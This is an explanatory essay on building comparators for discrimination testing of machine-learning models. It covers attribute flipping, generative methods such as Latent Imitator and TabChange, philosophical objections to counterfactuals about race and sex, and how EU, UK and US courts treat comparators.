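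*FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) describes a Black cleaner who works 80 hours a week. The model predicted a high income when the record listed him as male and a husband. Changing only the sex, which produced a female husband, switched the prediction to low income. Changing "husband" to "wife" as well switched it back to high, so the apparent discrimination disappeared once the record was consistent.

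They corrected 100 randomly chosen test cases by hand. The plain flip had raised a false alarm in 20.4% of the fair cases and missed 27.5% of the discriminatory ones. These percentages fit 49 fair and 51 discriminatory cases, which would mean that 37 of the 47 reported pairs were still discriminatory after correction and that the flip had missed another 14.

People may disagree about the right correction. In a class exercise, 9 of 17 students managed to build a female counterpart who got a worse result than the original man. In all 12 of their reviews, classmates accepted these counterparts as possible people, but in half of the reviews they objected that the counterpart differed too much from the man. Some students thought a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife.

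Simple checks catch few of these errors. ADF keeps every value within its allowed range, but that still permits a person recorded as both "female" and "husband". *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) acknowledges that unrealistic counterparts can lead testers to overstate discrimination, and suggests rules such as a minimum age for being married. With this approach, someone would have to write a rule for every impossible combination. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey, lists generating natural inputs as an open problem and gives the example of a loan to a 10-year-old.

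### What an impossible pair proves

Training data constrain a model's answers mainly for records like those in the data. Suppose every married person in the data is either a man recorded as a husband or a woman recorded as a wife, and two models score them as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points for being male | 0 | 10 |
| Points for being a husband | 20 | 10 |
| Male husband's total | 20 | 20 |
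| Female wife's total | 0 | 0 |
| Female husband's total | 20 | 10 |

With a pass mark of 15, both models pass every real husband and fail every real wife. Both fit the data equally well, so chance or a technical setting could determine which one training produces. Yet flipping the husband's sex detects discrimination only in model B, even though model A also fails every real wife.

The case for counting such pairs is that model B does use sex. Sex is the only feature that changed, so it must explain the different result, and one pair is enough to refute a company's claim that its model ignores sex. Galhotra and colleagues also argue that testing only real-world inputs can hide discrimination. A combination of features missing from old records may turn up later, for example when a lender enters a new market.

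This argument proves direct dependence, but it doesn't show that the model treats any real person worse. Rates among invented people also don't show how many real people are affected. In measurements by Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023, *Latent Imitator*), random testing made a neural network trained on the Adult data look much fairer than it was on real records. Changing race altered the result for 7.1% of random records but 16.3% of real ones, and changing age altered it for 10.7% of random records but 26.9% of real ones.

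### Searching among realistic records

Xiao and colleagues wanted test cases that could plausibly occur. Latent Imitator searches the internal space of a generative adversarial network, in five steps:

1. Train the network on real records, so that its generator turns lists of random numbers, or latent codes, into realistic records.
2. Generate a million records, run the tested model on them, and keep the codes for which it gives a confident answer.
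3. Fit a linear boundary, w·z + b = 0, between the codes that lead to approval and those that lead to rejection.
4. Move each code z straight to that boundary, z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w, where w has length one.
5. Generate records from z₀ and from a point on either side, z₀ ± 0.3w. Flip the protected attribute in each and compare the model's answers.

A small change is most likely to alter the result for records near the boundary. The method replaces ADF's gradual search with a single calculation, and in tests limited to an hour it found about 150,000 discriminatory records per neural network on average.

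To measure naturalness, the researchers compared the invented records with the real ones in two ways:

naturalness = ½ (average similarity of single features + average similarity of pairs of features).

The first part compares how each feature's values are distributed, and the second compares how two features vary together. Latent Imitator scored 80% to 83%, and six earlier tools scored 41% to 74%.

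These scores describe whole collections of records, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that four in five reported cases would pass a manual check like Yu and colleagues'. The scores also describe only the records before the flip. Latent Imitator still makes the comparator by changing one value, so a realistic record of a husband can become a record of a female husband.

Xiao and colleagues defend flipping protected attributes by reporting that these attributes correlate only weakly with other features, with an average correlation of 0.09 in the Adult data. But a low average can hide a strong link between two particular features, and Dahal, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *TabChange* that sex and household relationship had the second-strongest link of any two features in the same data.

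### Measuring a comparator's quality

A tester can check five properties of a comparator. In the table, G(x) is the comparator made for person x, and the averages are over everyone tested.

| Property | Measure | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the target group | Share of comparators that break no pattern found in real records | 100% |
| Stays close to the complainant | Average of ‖x − G(x)‖ | As low as possible |
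| Has the new attribute | Share that a separate classifier assigns to the new group | 100% |
| Returns when reversed | Average of ‖x − G′(G(x))‖, where G′ changes the attribute back | 0 |
| Stays put when nothing changes | Average of ‖x − G₀(x)‖, where G₀ runs the method with the attribute unaltered | 0 |

For tabular data, the classifier in the third row must not be given the protected attribute, or every flip will score 100%. Without that column, it would probably classify a woman listed as a husband as a man. Edited faces did well on similar checks by Chen and colleagues and by Jung and colleagues, though Jung and colleagues had first discarded most of their pairs.

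FlipTest's stability experiment, which mapped a group to itself, was a version of the last check. An autoencoder may fail that check because its decoder rarely rebuilds a record exactly. A plain flip passes the last two checks perfectly.

A method can also pass the reversal check automatically. When Xiao and colleagues extended Latent Imitator to photographs, they changed a face's apparent sex by reflecting its latent code across a boundary between male and female faces. Reflecting the code twice restores the original, even if the boundary is in the wrong place.

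Dahal and colleagues compared their own method, TabChange, with a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model on the first two properties. TabChange first measures how much the protected attribute reveals about each of the other features. If every link is weak, it flips only the attribute. Otherwise, it trains an encoder to remove the attribute from a person's latent code while a second network is trained to predict the attribute from that code. It then rebuilds the record with the attribute's new value.

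They call a comparator *valid* if it breaks no pattern in the data and no competing method produced a natural comparator closer to the original person. Each cell below gives the share of natural comparators, their average distance from the original person and the share that were valid.

| Data and attribute | Autoencoder | Diffusion | TabChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 100%; 3.47; 33% | 83%; 3.87; 5% | 99.8%; 2.75; 64% |
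| Adult, race | 99.9%; 3.26; 1% | 98%; 2.18; 2% | 100%; 1.41; 100% |
| German credit, age | 79%; 8.08; 32% | 46%; 3.45; 11% | 43%; 1.41; 43% |
| US health coverage, sex | 99.9%; 2.34; 97% | 77%; 3.87; 1% | 99%; 4.52; 2% |

TabChange had the highest valid rate in 8 of 11 tests, but in five of those eight it had only flipped the attribute. A flip always wins on closeness, because no method can change the attribute and alter less. In the credit data, 57% of the flipped records broke a pattern, compared with 21% of the autoencoder's, and the flip still won. (The credit results for sex alone are identical to those for sex and age together, so one set is probably a copying error.)

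Closeness is also a poor goal when the complainant needs an adjusted comparator. Mike, with 12 papers, is always a closer match for Clara than Vincent is, however much motherhood reduced her output. A similar choice is implicit in TabChange's threshold for a weak link. In the COMPAS data, TabChange changes race but not the number of previous offences, because the statistical link between them is weak. Whether to adjust a criminal record for the effects of race is a question about policing that can't be settled with a threshold of 0.1.

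### A wrong comparator with perfect scores

Data alone can't determine the right counterpart, so a generator can do well on all five measures and still produce the wrong counterpart for everyone. Suppose two women earn €30,000 and €40,000, and two men earn €40,000 and €50,000. Because we invented the example, we can specify what each woman would have earned as a man. A generator without this information adds the average gap of €10,000 to each woman's salary.

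| Woman's salary | Generator's counterpart | True counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | €40,000 | €50,000 |
| €40,000 | €50,000 | €40,000 |

Both sets of counterparts have exactly the salaries of the real men, and their average distance from the women is €10,000 in both cases. A classifier that predicts sex from salary produces the same results for both sets. Subtracting €10,000 from the salary of each of the generator's counterparts recovers the original woman, and if her sex doesn't change, the generator adds nothing to her salary.

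A bank that lends only to people who earn at least €45,000 rejects both women. The generator's comparators undermine the complaint of the first woman, who lost €20,000 because of her sex, and support a complaint by the second, who lost nothing because of hers.

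## Whether a person of another race or sex can be imagined

The salary example assumed that each woman would have earned some definite amount as a man, even though no data could reveal it. Several legal scholars and philosophers reject assumptions of this kind because they doubt that "the same person, but white" describes anyone.

### Race as more than a trait

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed structural causal models, cites a US court decision in support of a causal account of discrimination. The court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same", according to an essay in the online publication Phenomenal World (2019).

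In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this question misdescribes both race and discrimination. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on make-up to look white. A shopkeeper then gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral.

Kohler-Hausmann agrees that the shopkeeper discriminates if he makes Murphy pay when he returns without the make-up. But she denies that the difference between the two visits is what makes it discrimination. A shopkeeper who charged only people with freckles would be unkind or irrational, but race, unlike freckles, determines where people live and which schools they attend, because of slavery, segregation and much else. On this *constructivist* view, a racial category consists of social practices and meanings, and skin colour only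 marks who belongs to it. Discrimination is therefore a *thick ethical concept*, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for words such as "chivalry" that describe and judge at once. People can apply such a word only if they know how a particular society works.

If race has shaped someone's schooling, speech and prospects since birth, nobody of another race has lived the same life. A researcher could try to remove every difference except skin colour, but would then be testing only for a dislike of skin colour. Such a dislike matters more than a dislike of freckles only because skin colour is tied to the differences in people's lives that the researcher has removed.

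Even writing two equal CVs is difficult. Suppose both applicants have a high school diploma, and the employer knows that schools in the city's Black neighbourhoods are worse. The employer may value the diploma less when the applicant has a Black name. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly white school, but this might change the employer's other assumptions about the Black applicant. Adding a test score doesn't help if scores reflect the same unequal schools.

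An employer who values the same diploma less when a Black applicant holds it is arguably doing what the test should detect. Kohler-Hausmann can agree, since she regards such studies as valuable evidence. She thinks they are persuasive because most people believe applicants with those credentials deserve equal treatment, not because the researcher has isolated race.

### Causes and constituents

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to sex and to causal graphs. A stone hitting a window causes it to break, whereas hydrogen and oxygen atoms are *constitutive* of a water molecule, meaning that they make it what it is rather than cause it.

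Causal graphs rely on *modularity*, the assumption that an analyst can change one relationship without changing the others. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". The analyst could send every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and in the graph, Catholicism would otherwise be unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that Mass is part of what Catholicism is. One Catholic can stop attending without changing the religion, but if all of them stopped, it would become something else.

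They make the same argument about graduate admissions at Berkeley, where causal analysts hold the choice of department fixed to find the "direct" effect of sex. They argue that the association between maths and men is part of what sex means in society. If women and men applied to maths equally often, sex would mean something different, so results from that imagined world may not show whether Berkeley discriminated in the real one.

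This argument depends on which facts make up a category such as race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "thin" constructivism from a "thick" one. On the thin view, appearance and ancestry determine a person's race, although society gives them their importance. On the thick view, social facts such as schooling and housing are also part of a person's race. Someone who holds the thin view can still treat schooling as an effect of race.

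The thick view seems to imply that people could change race by moving house. Its defenders reply that no single feature is enough to determine a person's race, and that the thin view cannot easily explain people who pass as members of another race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support their position with the example of attached earlobes. An admissions officer who dislikes them is merely odd, but if society steered people with attached earlobes away from maths, there would be a reason to forbid discrimination against them. This explains well why the law protects some traits and not others. It doesn't prove that the social facts are part of the category, because a supporter of the thin view can say that race is ancestry and appearance, and that it needs protection because of how society treats people on that basis.

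### Nora and the nearest possible world

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what would make it true that Nora, a rejected applicant, would have been admitted if she had not been Latina. On a standard philosophical account, from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, the claim is true if Nora is admitted in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina.

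Kasirzadeh and Smart object that the idea of a "most similar" world is too vague. Nora might have the same grades in one such world, and better schools and higher grades in another, so the university could reject her in the first and admit her in the second. Pearl answers that people share a mental model of how the world works and use it to decide what to keep fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different positions and so form different models.

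They also argue that the main theories of race offer little support for such a change. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, they doubt that anyone can vary it without also varying the injustice that the concept helps people fight. They reject the remaining theory, that race is biological, as outdated.

Kasirzadeh and Smart's case against counterfactuals about socially constructed traits is weak. Citizenship is socially constructed too, yet "if Nora had been a citizen, she would have qualified for the grant" makes sense. Race is harder because if Nora's race had been different, much else about her might have been different too. They also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about a person the same, but the method of Kusner and colleagues recalculates every feature that depends on the protected attribute. Kasirzadeh and Smart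 raise a better question about how a modeller knows which features depend on it.

They propose that designers state ten kinds of assumption before using a counterfactual. These include which theory of race the designers have adopted and why, whom they consulted, and whether the answer changes under a different method.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

A common reply is to change the decision-maker's perception of the person instead of the person. As Kohler-Hausmann explains, the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin treat the decision-maker as the subject of the experiment and perceived race as the treatment. We then have to imagine only a shopkeeper who believes that his customer is white, not a white Eddie Murphy. Anything that happened before the two met counts as background, even if race shaped it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in research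 on causal inference and say that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", the US term for direct discrimination.

Kohler-Hausmann replies that perceived race affects how decision-makers interpret everything else about a candidate, including the diploma. They don't perceive a neutral candidate and then add a race. The approach also requires a moment before the decision-maker learns the person's race. Police commanders deciding where to send patrols have no such moment, because they already know the racial make-up of each neighbourhood.

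The philosopher Naftali Weinberger proposes that experiments change signals of race, such as names, rather than race itself. Mossé and colleagues object that every disputed feature, including university and income, would then have to count as a signal, which would leave only the thin view of race. They also cite evidence that a name alone can change how people interpret an applicant's university, home town and work experience.

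These objections have less force when the decision-maker is software. An auditor can show that a model depends on a name or a table entry by editing it. The auditor needs a theory of race only to claim that the edit stands for race rather than, say, social class.

### Race at another level of description

Mossé and colleagues offer the strongest rejoinder, because they accept the thick view for the sake of argument and still defend causal models. They imagine a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue necessarily changes its shade too, for example from crimson to cyan. A causal graph with both colour and shade would therefore violate modularity, yet the object's colour clearly causes the pecking.

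Their solution is to use two models, one with shades and one with broad colours, and a rule that assigns each shade to a colour. The simpler model is sound if it meets the condition of *causal consistency*, which requires that changing crimson to cyan in the detailed model has the same effect as changing red to blue in the simple one. Race can likewise be a summary of many detailed features, such as ancestry, name and schooling. Changing race then means changing some of those features, which is no longer a flaw in the model.

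This removes the logical obstacle but leaves a practical one. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV may not have the same effect as changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. Suppose changing the name lowers an applicant's chance of a callback by 2 percentage points, changing the university lowers it by 9 and changing the neighbourhood lowers it by 1. The average is 4 points, which isn't close to any of the three effects. Mossé and colleagues accept that combining such effects requires a moral judgement about which of them matter. They also leave open whether any plausible definition of race would pass the consistency test across different settings.

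The tester must still decide what to change along with the attribute. In *Bostock*, a US Supreme Court case about an employer who fired a gay man, the majority and the dissenters chose different comparators, and each side could say it had changed only his sex. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

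Michele Loi, Francesco Nappo and Eleonora Viganò also defend a counterfactual account. According to Mossé and colleagues, they argue that all objectionable discrimination, including indirect discrimination, requires the protected attribute to have caused worse treatment. Kohler-Hausmann's point that a true counterfactual is not enough to establish discrimination doesn't refute this, because they claim only that the counterfactual is necessary. The disagreement is over whether discrimination can occur when no such counterfactual is true.

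### One applicant and her school

Álvarez and Ruggieri offer the adjusted comparator in response to Kohler-Hausmann. They agree that the all-else-equal comparator ignores how race shapes people's lives, and suggest that an adjusted one may be better when an employer relies on information such as the name of an applicant's high school.

Maya is a hypothetical Black applicant from a segregated city with two high schools, Southside, which is mostly Black, and Northside, which is mostly white. She went to Southside and scored 68 on an employer's test. The employer adds 5 points for a Southside diploma or 10 for a Northside diploma, and hires anyone with at least 80 points. Maya has 73. A causal model estimates that if she had been white, she would have gone to Northside, and that better teaching there would have raised her test score to 74.

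| White comparator | School | Test score | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All else equal | Southside | 68 | 73 | Rejected |
| School adjusted | Northside | 68 | 78 | Rejected |
| School and test score adjusted | Northside | 74 | 84 | Hired |

The adjusted comparators allow for an effect of race on Maya's education, but the model still produces them by switching her race and recalculating the rest. Related methods let the analyst choose which effects of race count as unfair. Another essay in Phenomenal World (2019) criticizes them because they too begin with race "toggled white or black atop a causal diagram".

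The switch is less of a problem for Maya's complaint than the critics suggest. If every Black student in the city went to Northside, its diploma might mean something different to employers, but moving one student would not change either school's reputation. Mossé and colleagues make a similar allowance for small experiments. The arithmetic is also the same whether Maya's school is an effect of her race or part of it, because her counterpart went to Northside in both cases. The tester can therefore still use the adjusted comparator if they stop claiming to have isolated the effect of race.

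But it gives no basis for choosing between the last two rows of the table. Someone must judge whether this employer should answer for the effects of segregated schools on test scores, and Kohler-Hausmann says no statistical method can settle this kind of moral question. Álvarez and Ruggieri complain that she offers no alternative to the current model. She does define discrimination as acting on or reproducing some aspect of a category in a morally objectionable way. But she provides no procedure for applying this definition, and says that doing so would first require a theory of justice.

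### Who counts as similar

A tester could look for similar real people instead of imagining someone. This raises an older problem, which Peter Westen described in *The Empty Idea of Equality*. The law requires decision-makers to treat similar people similarly. As Álvarez and Ruggieri summarise Westen's argument, this requirement is circular because we must decide what makes people equal before we can say that two people are.

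Suppose Ben, a white applicant from Northside, scored 70 on the test and got the job with 80 points. He and Maya have similar scores but different schools. If school is a legitimate reason to prefer one applicant to another, they are not similar, and the employer may treat them differently. Otherwise, they are similar and Maya has a case.

Learning the distance from data doesn't avoid this judgement. Suppose software learns from the employer's past decisions to give school a weight of 0.8 and the test a weight of 0.2. If attending different schools counts as a difference of 1 and a two-point gap on the test counts as 0.02, Ben is about 0.80 away from Maya. That is too far for him to be her comparator if the maximum distance is 0.3, but reversing the weights puts him about 0.22 away, and he qualifies. The employer's own criteria therefore become part of the test, as they do with the weights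 that Zhang and Wu took from a causal graph.

Weights learned from people's ratings of similarity would reflect the raters' judgements instead. The cost function in optimal transport has the same problem. It determined who flipped in the earlier example of five women and five men.

Álvarez and Ruggieri conclude that nobody can sell such a tool as unbiased, and that choosing weights for job applicants requires agreement among the people with a stake in the result. They also suggest that a causal model settles the choice of distance by turning it into a question about what would have happened. But their method uses Gower's distance to find real people near the counterpart, so it also needs a judgement about similarity.

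Some distances are still better than others, despite the circularity. For example, the parties could agree that a person's school may count only as far as it predicts job performance, and then argue about whether the weights meet that standard.

### Which tests the objections defeat

The critics' arguments are most damaging to claims about "the effect of race alone". They also undermine the conclusion that an employer did not discriminate if that conclusion rests on finding no racial gap after matching people on school and neighbourhood. Counterfactual fairness is especially vulnerable to these arguments because its definition refers to the same person in two different groups. It can still serve as an explicit policy about which features to adjust.

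Attribute flipping can still provide evidence that a model depends on an entry, but not that the dependence is wrong. As Kasirzadeh and Smart note, medical researchers use protected attributes in work on prostate cancer screening, and a screening model *should* change its advice when the patient's recorded sex changes.

CV experiments also remain useful, but their results apply only to applicants like the invented ones. Mossé and colleagues point out that few real people may match a given combination of name and credentials. A comparison of Black and white graduates of mostly white schools is still relevant to anyone who thinks the two groups should have the same opportunities, but finding no gap would not show that employers treat Black graduates of other schools fairly.

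Situation testing and FlipTest's exact pairing compare real people, so neither requires assuming that a white version of Maya exists. But both choose the comparators solely by a distance or cost function, so Westen's argument applies fully to both.

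## How courts and regulators treat comparators

Courts compare people despite Westen's objection, and judges decide case by case which differences matter. Their rules differ most on whether the comparator must be a real person.

### Hypothetical comparators in Europe

The EU's race equality directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The directives on sex and on employment use the same words. Claimants can therefore compare their treatment with that of a current colleague, a predecessor or a hypothetical person.

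The last option could allow a generated comparator. A tester can't run a committee's decision on an invented person, so the court has to infer how the committee would have treated that person from how it treated real people and whether its stated reasons are credible.

A comparator's situation must be comparable to the claimant's but need not be identical. In *Hay* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a French bank that gave employees extra leave and a bonus when they married. The claimant had entered a civil partnership, the only legal union then open to same-sex couples. Marriage and civil partnership differed in several legal respects, but the court considered only the differences relevant to leave and bonuses and accepted the married employees as comparators.

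In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe this flexibility as deliberate and useful, but they also find that it has produced contradictory statistical tests and uneven protection across Europe. This is because courts decide case by case which group to use as the comparator, what evidence is relevant and how much disparity is acceptable. Developers therefore have no legally established distance function to use.

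In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 also allows a hypothetical comparator, but section 23 requires "no material difference" between the circumstances of the two cases. The leading decision, *Shamoon* (2003), applied a similar rule from Northern Ireland. Joan Shamoon, a chief inspector, was stopped by her superior from appraising junior officers after complaints about how she did it. She compared herself with two male chief inspectors who still carried out appraisals, but the House of Lords rejected them as comparators because nobody had complained about them. The right comparator was a hypothetical male chief inspector who had attracted similar complaints, and Shamoon had too little evidence that he would have been allowed to continue.

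A nearest-neighbour search could easily have picked the same two men, since they matched her in rank and work. If the records had no column for complaints, the output would not have revealed the problem. Lord Nicholls also suggested that tribunals can often set the comparator aside and ask directly why the employer acted as it did.

### When the burden of proof moves

Under the EU directives, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, describe the similar British rule and stress that a claimant need not prove intent, so an employer can lose even if it never meant its software to disadvantage women.

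Two EU cases help claimants who can't see how a decision was made. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less than men on average, and the pay system was too opaque for them to tell why. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination. Neither case concerned software, but a claimant could cite both against a company that refuses to disclose how its model works.

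Situation testing suits this stage because a presumption needs less evidence than a final finding. Sargeant and Magnusson report that UK courts resist fixed thresholds for statistical significance. Ana's bank rejected 70% of the women most like her and 30% of the men, and the confidence interval for the difference just included zero. A UK court could still weigh that gap alongside other evidence. It could also dismiss a highly significant gap if the bank showed that the matching had left out an important factor.

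Once the burden of proof shifts to the company, how it can respond depends on the type of claim. A company can defend an indirectly discriminatory rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. British law provides no such general defence for direct discrimination, except in cases about age.

US law gives claimants less help. Under the framework from *McDonnell Douglas* (1973), an employee who alleges direct discrimination makes an initial case, and the employer must then state a lawful reason for its decision. The employee must prove that this reason is a pretext, so the employee bears the burden of persuasion throughout.

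### "Similarly situated" employees in the United States

The main US employment statute does not mention comparators. In *Discrimination by Comparison*, Goldberg (2011) argued that courts had nevertheless turned them from useful evidence into a near-requirement. Close comparators were easier to find when large workplaces had many people in standardised jobs than in a mobile, knowledge-based economy, where an employee may be the only person who does a particular job.

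One of Goldberg's examples is Wendy Norville, a Black nurse whose hospital had adjusted the jobs of two disabled white nurses but refused to accommodate her disability. She lost this claim because she did not persuade the court that the other nurses had been held to the same standards and behaved similarly. In another case, the trial court rejected 24 proposed comparators.

Goldberg also objected that discrimination can occur when no comparator exists. Ann Hopkins, whose accounting firm denied her a partnership, won at the Supreme Court with evidence of sex stereotyping, even though the lower court had found no comparators. Goldberg recommended looking at the whole context and considering the hypothetical comparator used in Europe. Generated comparators would address the shortage of colleagues suitable for comparison, but would do little to help someone like Hopkins, whose best evidence was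 what her colleagues said about her.

Federal appeals courts disagree about how closely a comparator must match the plaintiff. The Fifth Circuit has required "nearly identical" circumstances. The Seventh Circuit takes a more flexible approach, as in *Coleman v. Donahoe* (2012). The US Postal Service dismissed Denise Coleman, a Black woman, after she told her psychiatrist that she had thoughts of killing her supervisor. The court accepted as comparators two white men who had threatened a colleague with a knife and kept their jobs.

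The Eleventh Circuit held in *Lewis v. Union City* (2019) that a plaintiff and her comparators must be "similarly situated in all material respects." Jacqueline Lewis, a Black detective, lost her job after her doctor advised against the Taser shock that her department's training required. She compared herself to white officers who had failed a fitness test and received time to improve. The court rejected these comparators, partly because the department had acted under different policies and years apart.

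Since Goldberg wrote, some courts have also made comparators less essential. In *Tynes* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a verdict for a dismissed manager even though her former employer objected to her comparators, because the question was whether the evidence as a whole could show discrimination.

Gower's distance fits these cases poorly because it lets similarities on some features offset differences on others. If a tester gives ten features equal weight, a colleague who matches on nine and differs completely on the tenth is only 0.1 away. The Eleventh Circuit may reject that match if the tenth feature is the applicable policy. A tester preparing evidence for a US court should require exact matches on the features the court treats as material, such as the policy and the disciplinary record, and use a distance only for the rest.

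### Which legal question each technique answers

An all-else-equal comparator mainly helps with direct discrimination and an adjusted one with indirect discrimination, but the fit is rarely exact.

| Evidence | Direct discrimination | Indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Past applicants matched on recorded features | Useful if the records include what the decision-maker considered | Little use, because matching can remove the disadvantage |
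| Attribute flip on the model itself | Strong evidence that the model uses the attribute | None |
| Rewritten CV or edited photograph | Useful if the edit changed nothing else relevant | Little |
| Optimal-transport pairs | Weak, because the paired people may differ in relevant ways | Can identify the affected people and a suspect criterion |
| Counterpart from a causal model | Weak if the decision-maker can point to the adjusted features | Can support a claim if the court accepts the model |
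| Invented person who could not exist | Shows that the model uses the attribute, but not that it harmed anyone | None |
| Selection rates for each group | Background evidence | The usual starting point |

Some outputs answer neither question, including counterfactual explanations, naturalness scores and the number of discriminatory pairs that a search tool finds.

The second row needs a qualification in Europe. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that UK and EU law treat a decision as direct discrimination if it relies on an *exact proxy*, a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic. The classic British case is *James v Eastleigh* (1990). The council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so only he had to pay. The House of Lords asked whether he would have had to pay *but for*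 his sex, and found that the council had discriminated.

An attribute flip could miss this discrimination. If the tester changes Mr James's sex but leaves "below pension age" in his record, he still has to pay. The tester must also change his pension status, just as Yu and colleagues changed "husband" to "wife" in records that listed a female husband. Removing sex from a model's inputs does not protect a company against this kind of claim if an exact proxy for sex remains.

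Indirect discrimination law generally starts by comparing groups. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, note that some of the tests European courts use match demographic parity. If a 15-paper rule gives tenure to 30% of women and 50% of men, Clara can begin with those two rates. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, a British claimant doesn't have to prove why a rule disadvantages women, or that it disadvantages every woman. Clara could therefore bring her claim without comparing herself with Vincent or using a causal model.

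She must still show a causal link between the rule and her own disadvantage. The university might argue that she published little for an unrelated reason. An adjusted comparator could help by estimating how much of her shortfall came from the disadvantage that affects women as a group.

### Whether a court would accept Vincent

In a direct discrimination claim, the obvious objection to Vincent as a comparator is that he has 18 publications while Clara has 12, and the university considers only publications. That difference is clearly material, so a British court applying section 23 would probably prefer Mike.

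Clara's lawyer could cite *James* in reply. The council argued that Mr James's comparator should be a woman who was also below pension age, but the House of Lords refused to treat pension status as a relevant circumstance because it depended on sex. By analogy, a publication record that reflects the unequal effects of parenthood should not count as a neutral circumstance.

The analogy is weak, however. A statute had set the pension ages by sex, so the adjustment for Mr James was certain and applied to every man of his age. The figure of six papers is an estimate that doesn't apply to women without children, and other mothers may have lost more or fewer papers.

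Wachter and colleagues give a broader argument for adjusted comparators. They distinguish *formal equality*, which means treating like cases alike, from *substantive equality*, which takes account of people's unequal starting positions. They argue from case law and legal scholarship that EU non-discrimination law ultimately aims at substantive equality. Álvarez and Ruggieri build on this argument by presenting the adjusted comparator as a way to apply that aim in an individual case.

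One of Wachter and colleagues' examples is the algorithm that set school exam grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It limited students' grades according to their schools' past results, which lowered the grades of strong students at weak schools and disproportionately affected students from ethnic minorities. An all-else-equal comparator from the same school would have faced the same limit, so comparing the two would have revealed no problem.

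Wachter and colleagues call a fairness measure *bias preserving* if a model that perfectly copies its training data always satisfies it, and *bias transforming* if such a model can fail it. For example, a model that reproduces all of a university's past tenure decisions makes no errors for men or women, so it passes any test that requires equal error rates, however few women received tenure. They classify counterfactual fairness as bias transforming because it requires someone to decide which effects of sex or race are acceptable. They say that 13 of the 20 measures they reviewed are bias preserving by definition, but their table marks only 11 that way. The other two, including the attribute flip, qualify only if perfect predictions are possible without using the protected attribute.

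This argument gives courts a reason to consider adjusted comparators but doesn't show that they must accept them. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about how to achieve substantive equality, and that EU law contains no clear general duty to take active steps towards it. They also recommend a group statistic rather than a counterfactual measure.

A court might also accept an adjusted comparator as evidence but still forbid an employer to make decisions that way, because Mike's complaint about extra credit for women would be a direct discrimination claim. Sargeant and Magnusson quote the UK Supreme Court's view that a policy directly favouring one racial group discriminates against everyone outside it, however good the motive. EU law allows limited positive action. After a successful claim, it is usually safer to change the rule for everyone, for example by judging publications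 per year of full-time work.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

The US counterpart of indirect discrimination is *disparate impact*. Under the employment statute, the claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If it does, the claimant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

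On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel narrowed the government's reading of these steps. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to likely intent. It reads disparate impact as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related, and says claimants must prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity.

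That last requirement is a particular problem for adjusted comparators. Vincent has more papers than Clara because of how families divide childcare, which would presumably count as an outside factor under the opinion. An attribute flip does better because it shows that the model itself responds to sex. It still doesn't prove that anyone intended this, and a US court may ask about intent.

The opinion leaves the statute in place, along with private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. A later administration could also reverse the opinion. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) overstates the opinion's conclusion by saying it declares disparate-impact liability under the statute unconstitutional, when the opinion keeps a narrow version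 of that liability. The article is more accurate in reporting that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their hiring tools.

The difficulty for employers is how to act on the results. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If a flip test shows that a model uses race, an employer can remove that dependence and say that it is ending unequal treatment. Repeatedly retraining the model until the groups' success rates match is legally riskier under this view.

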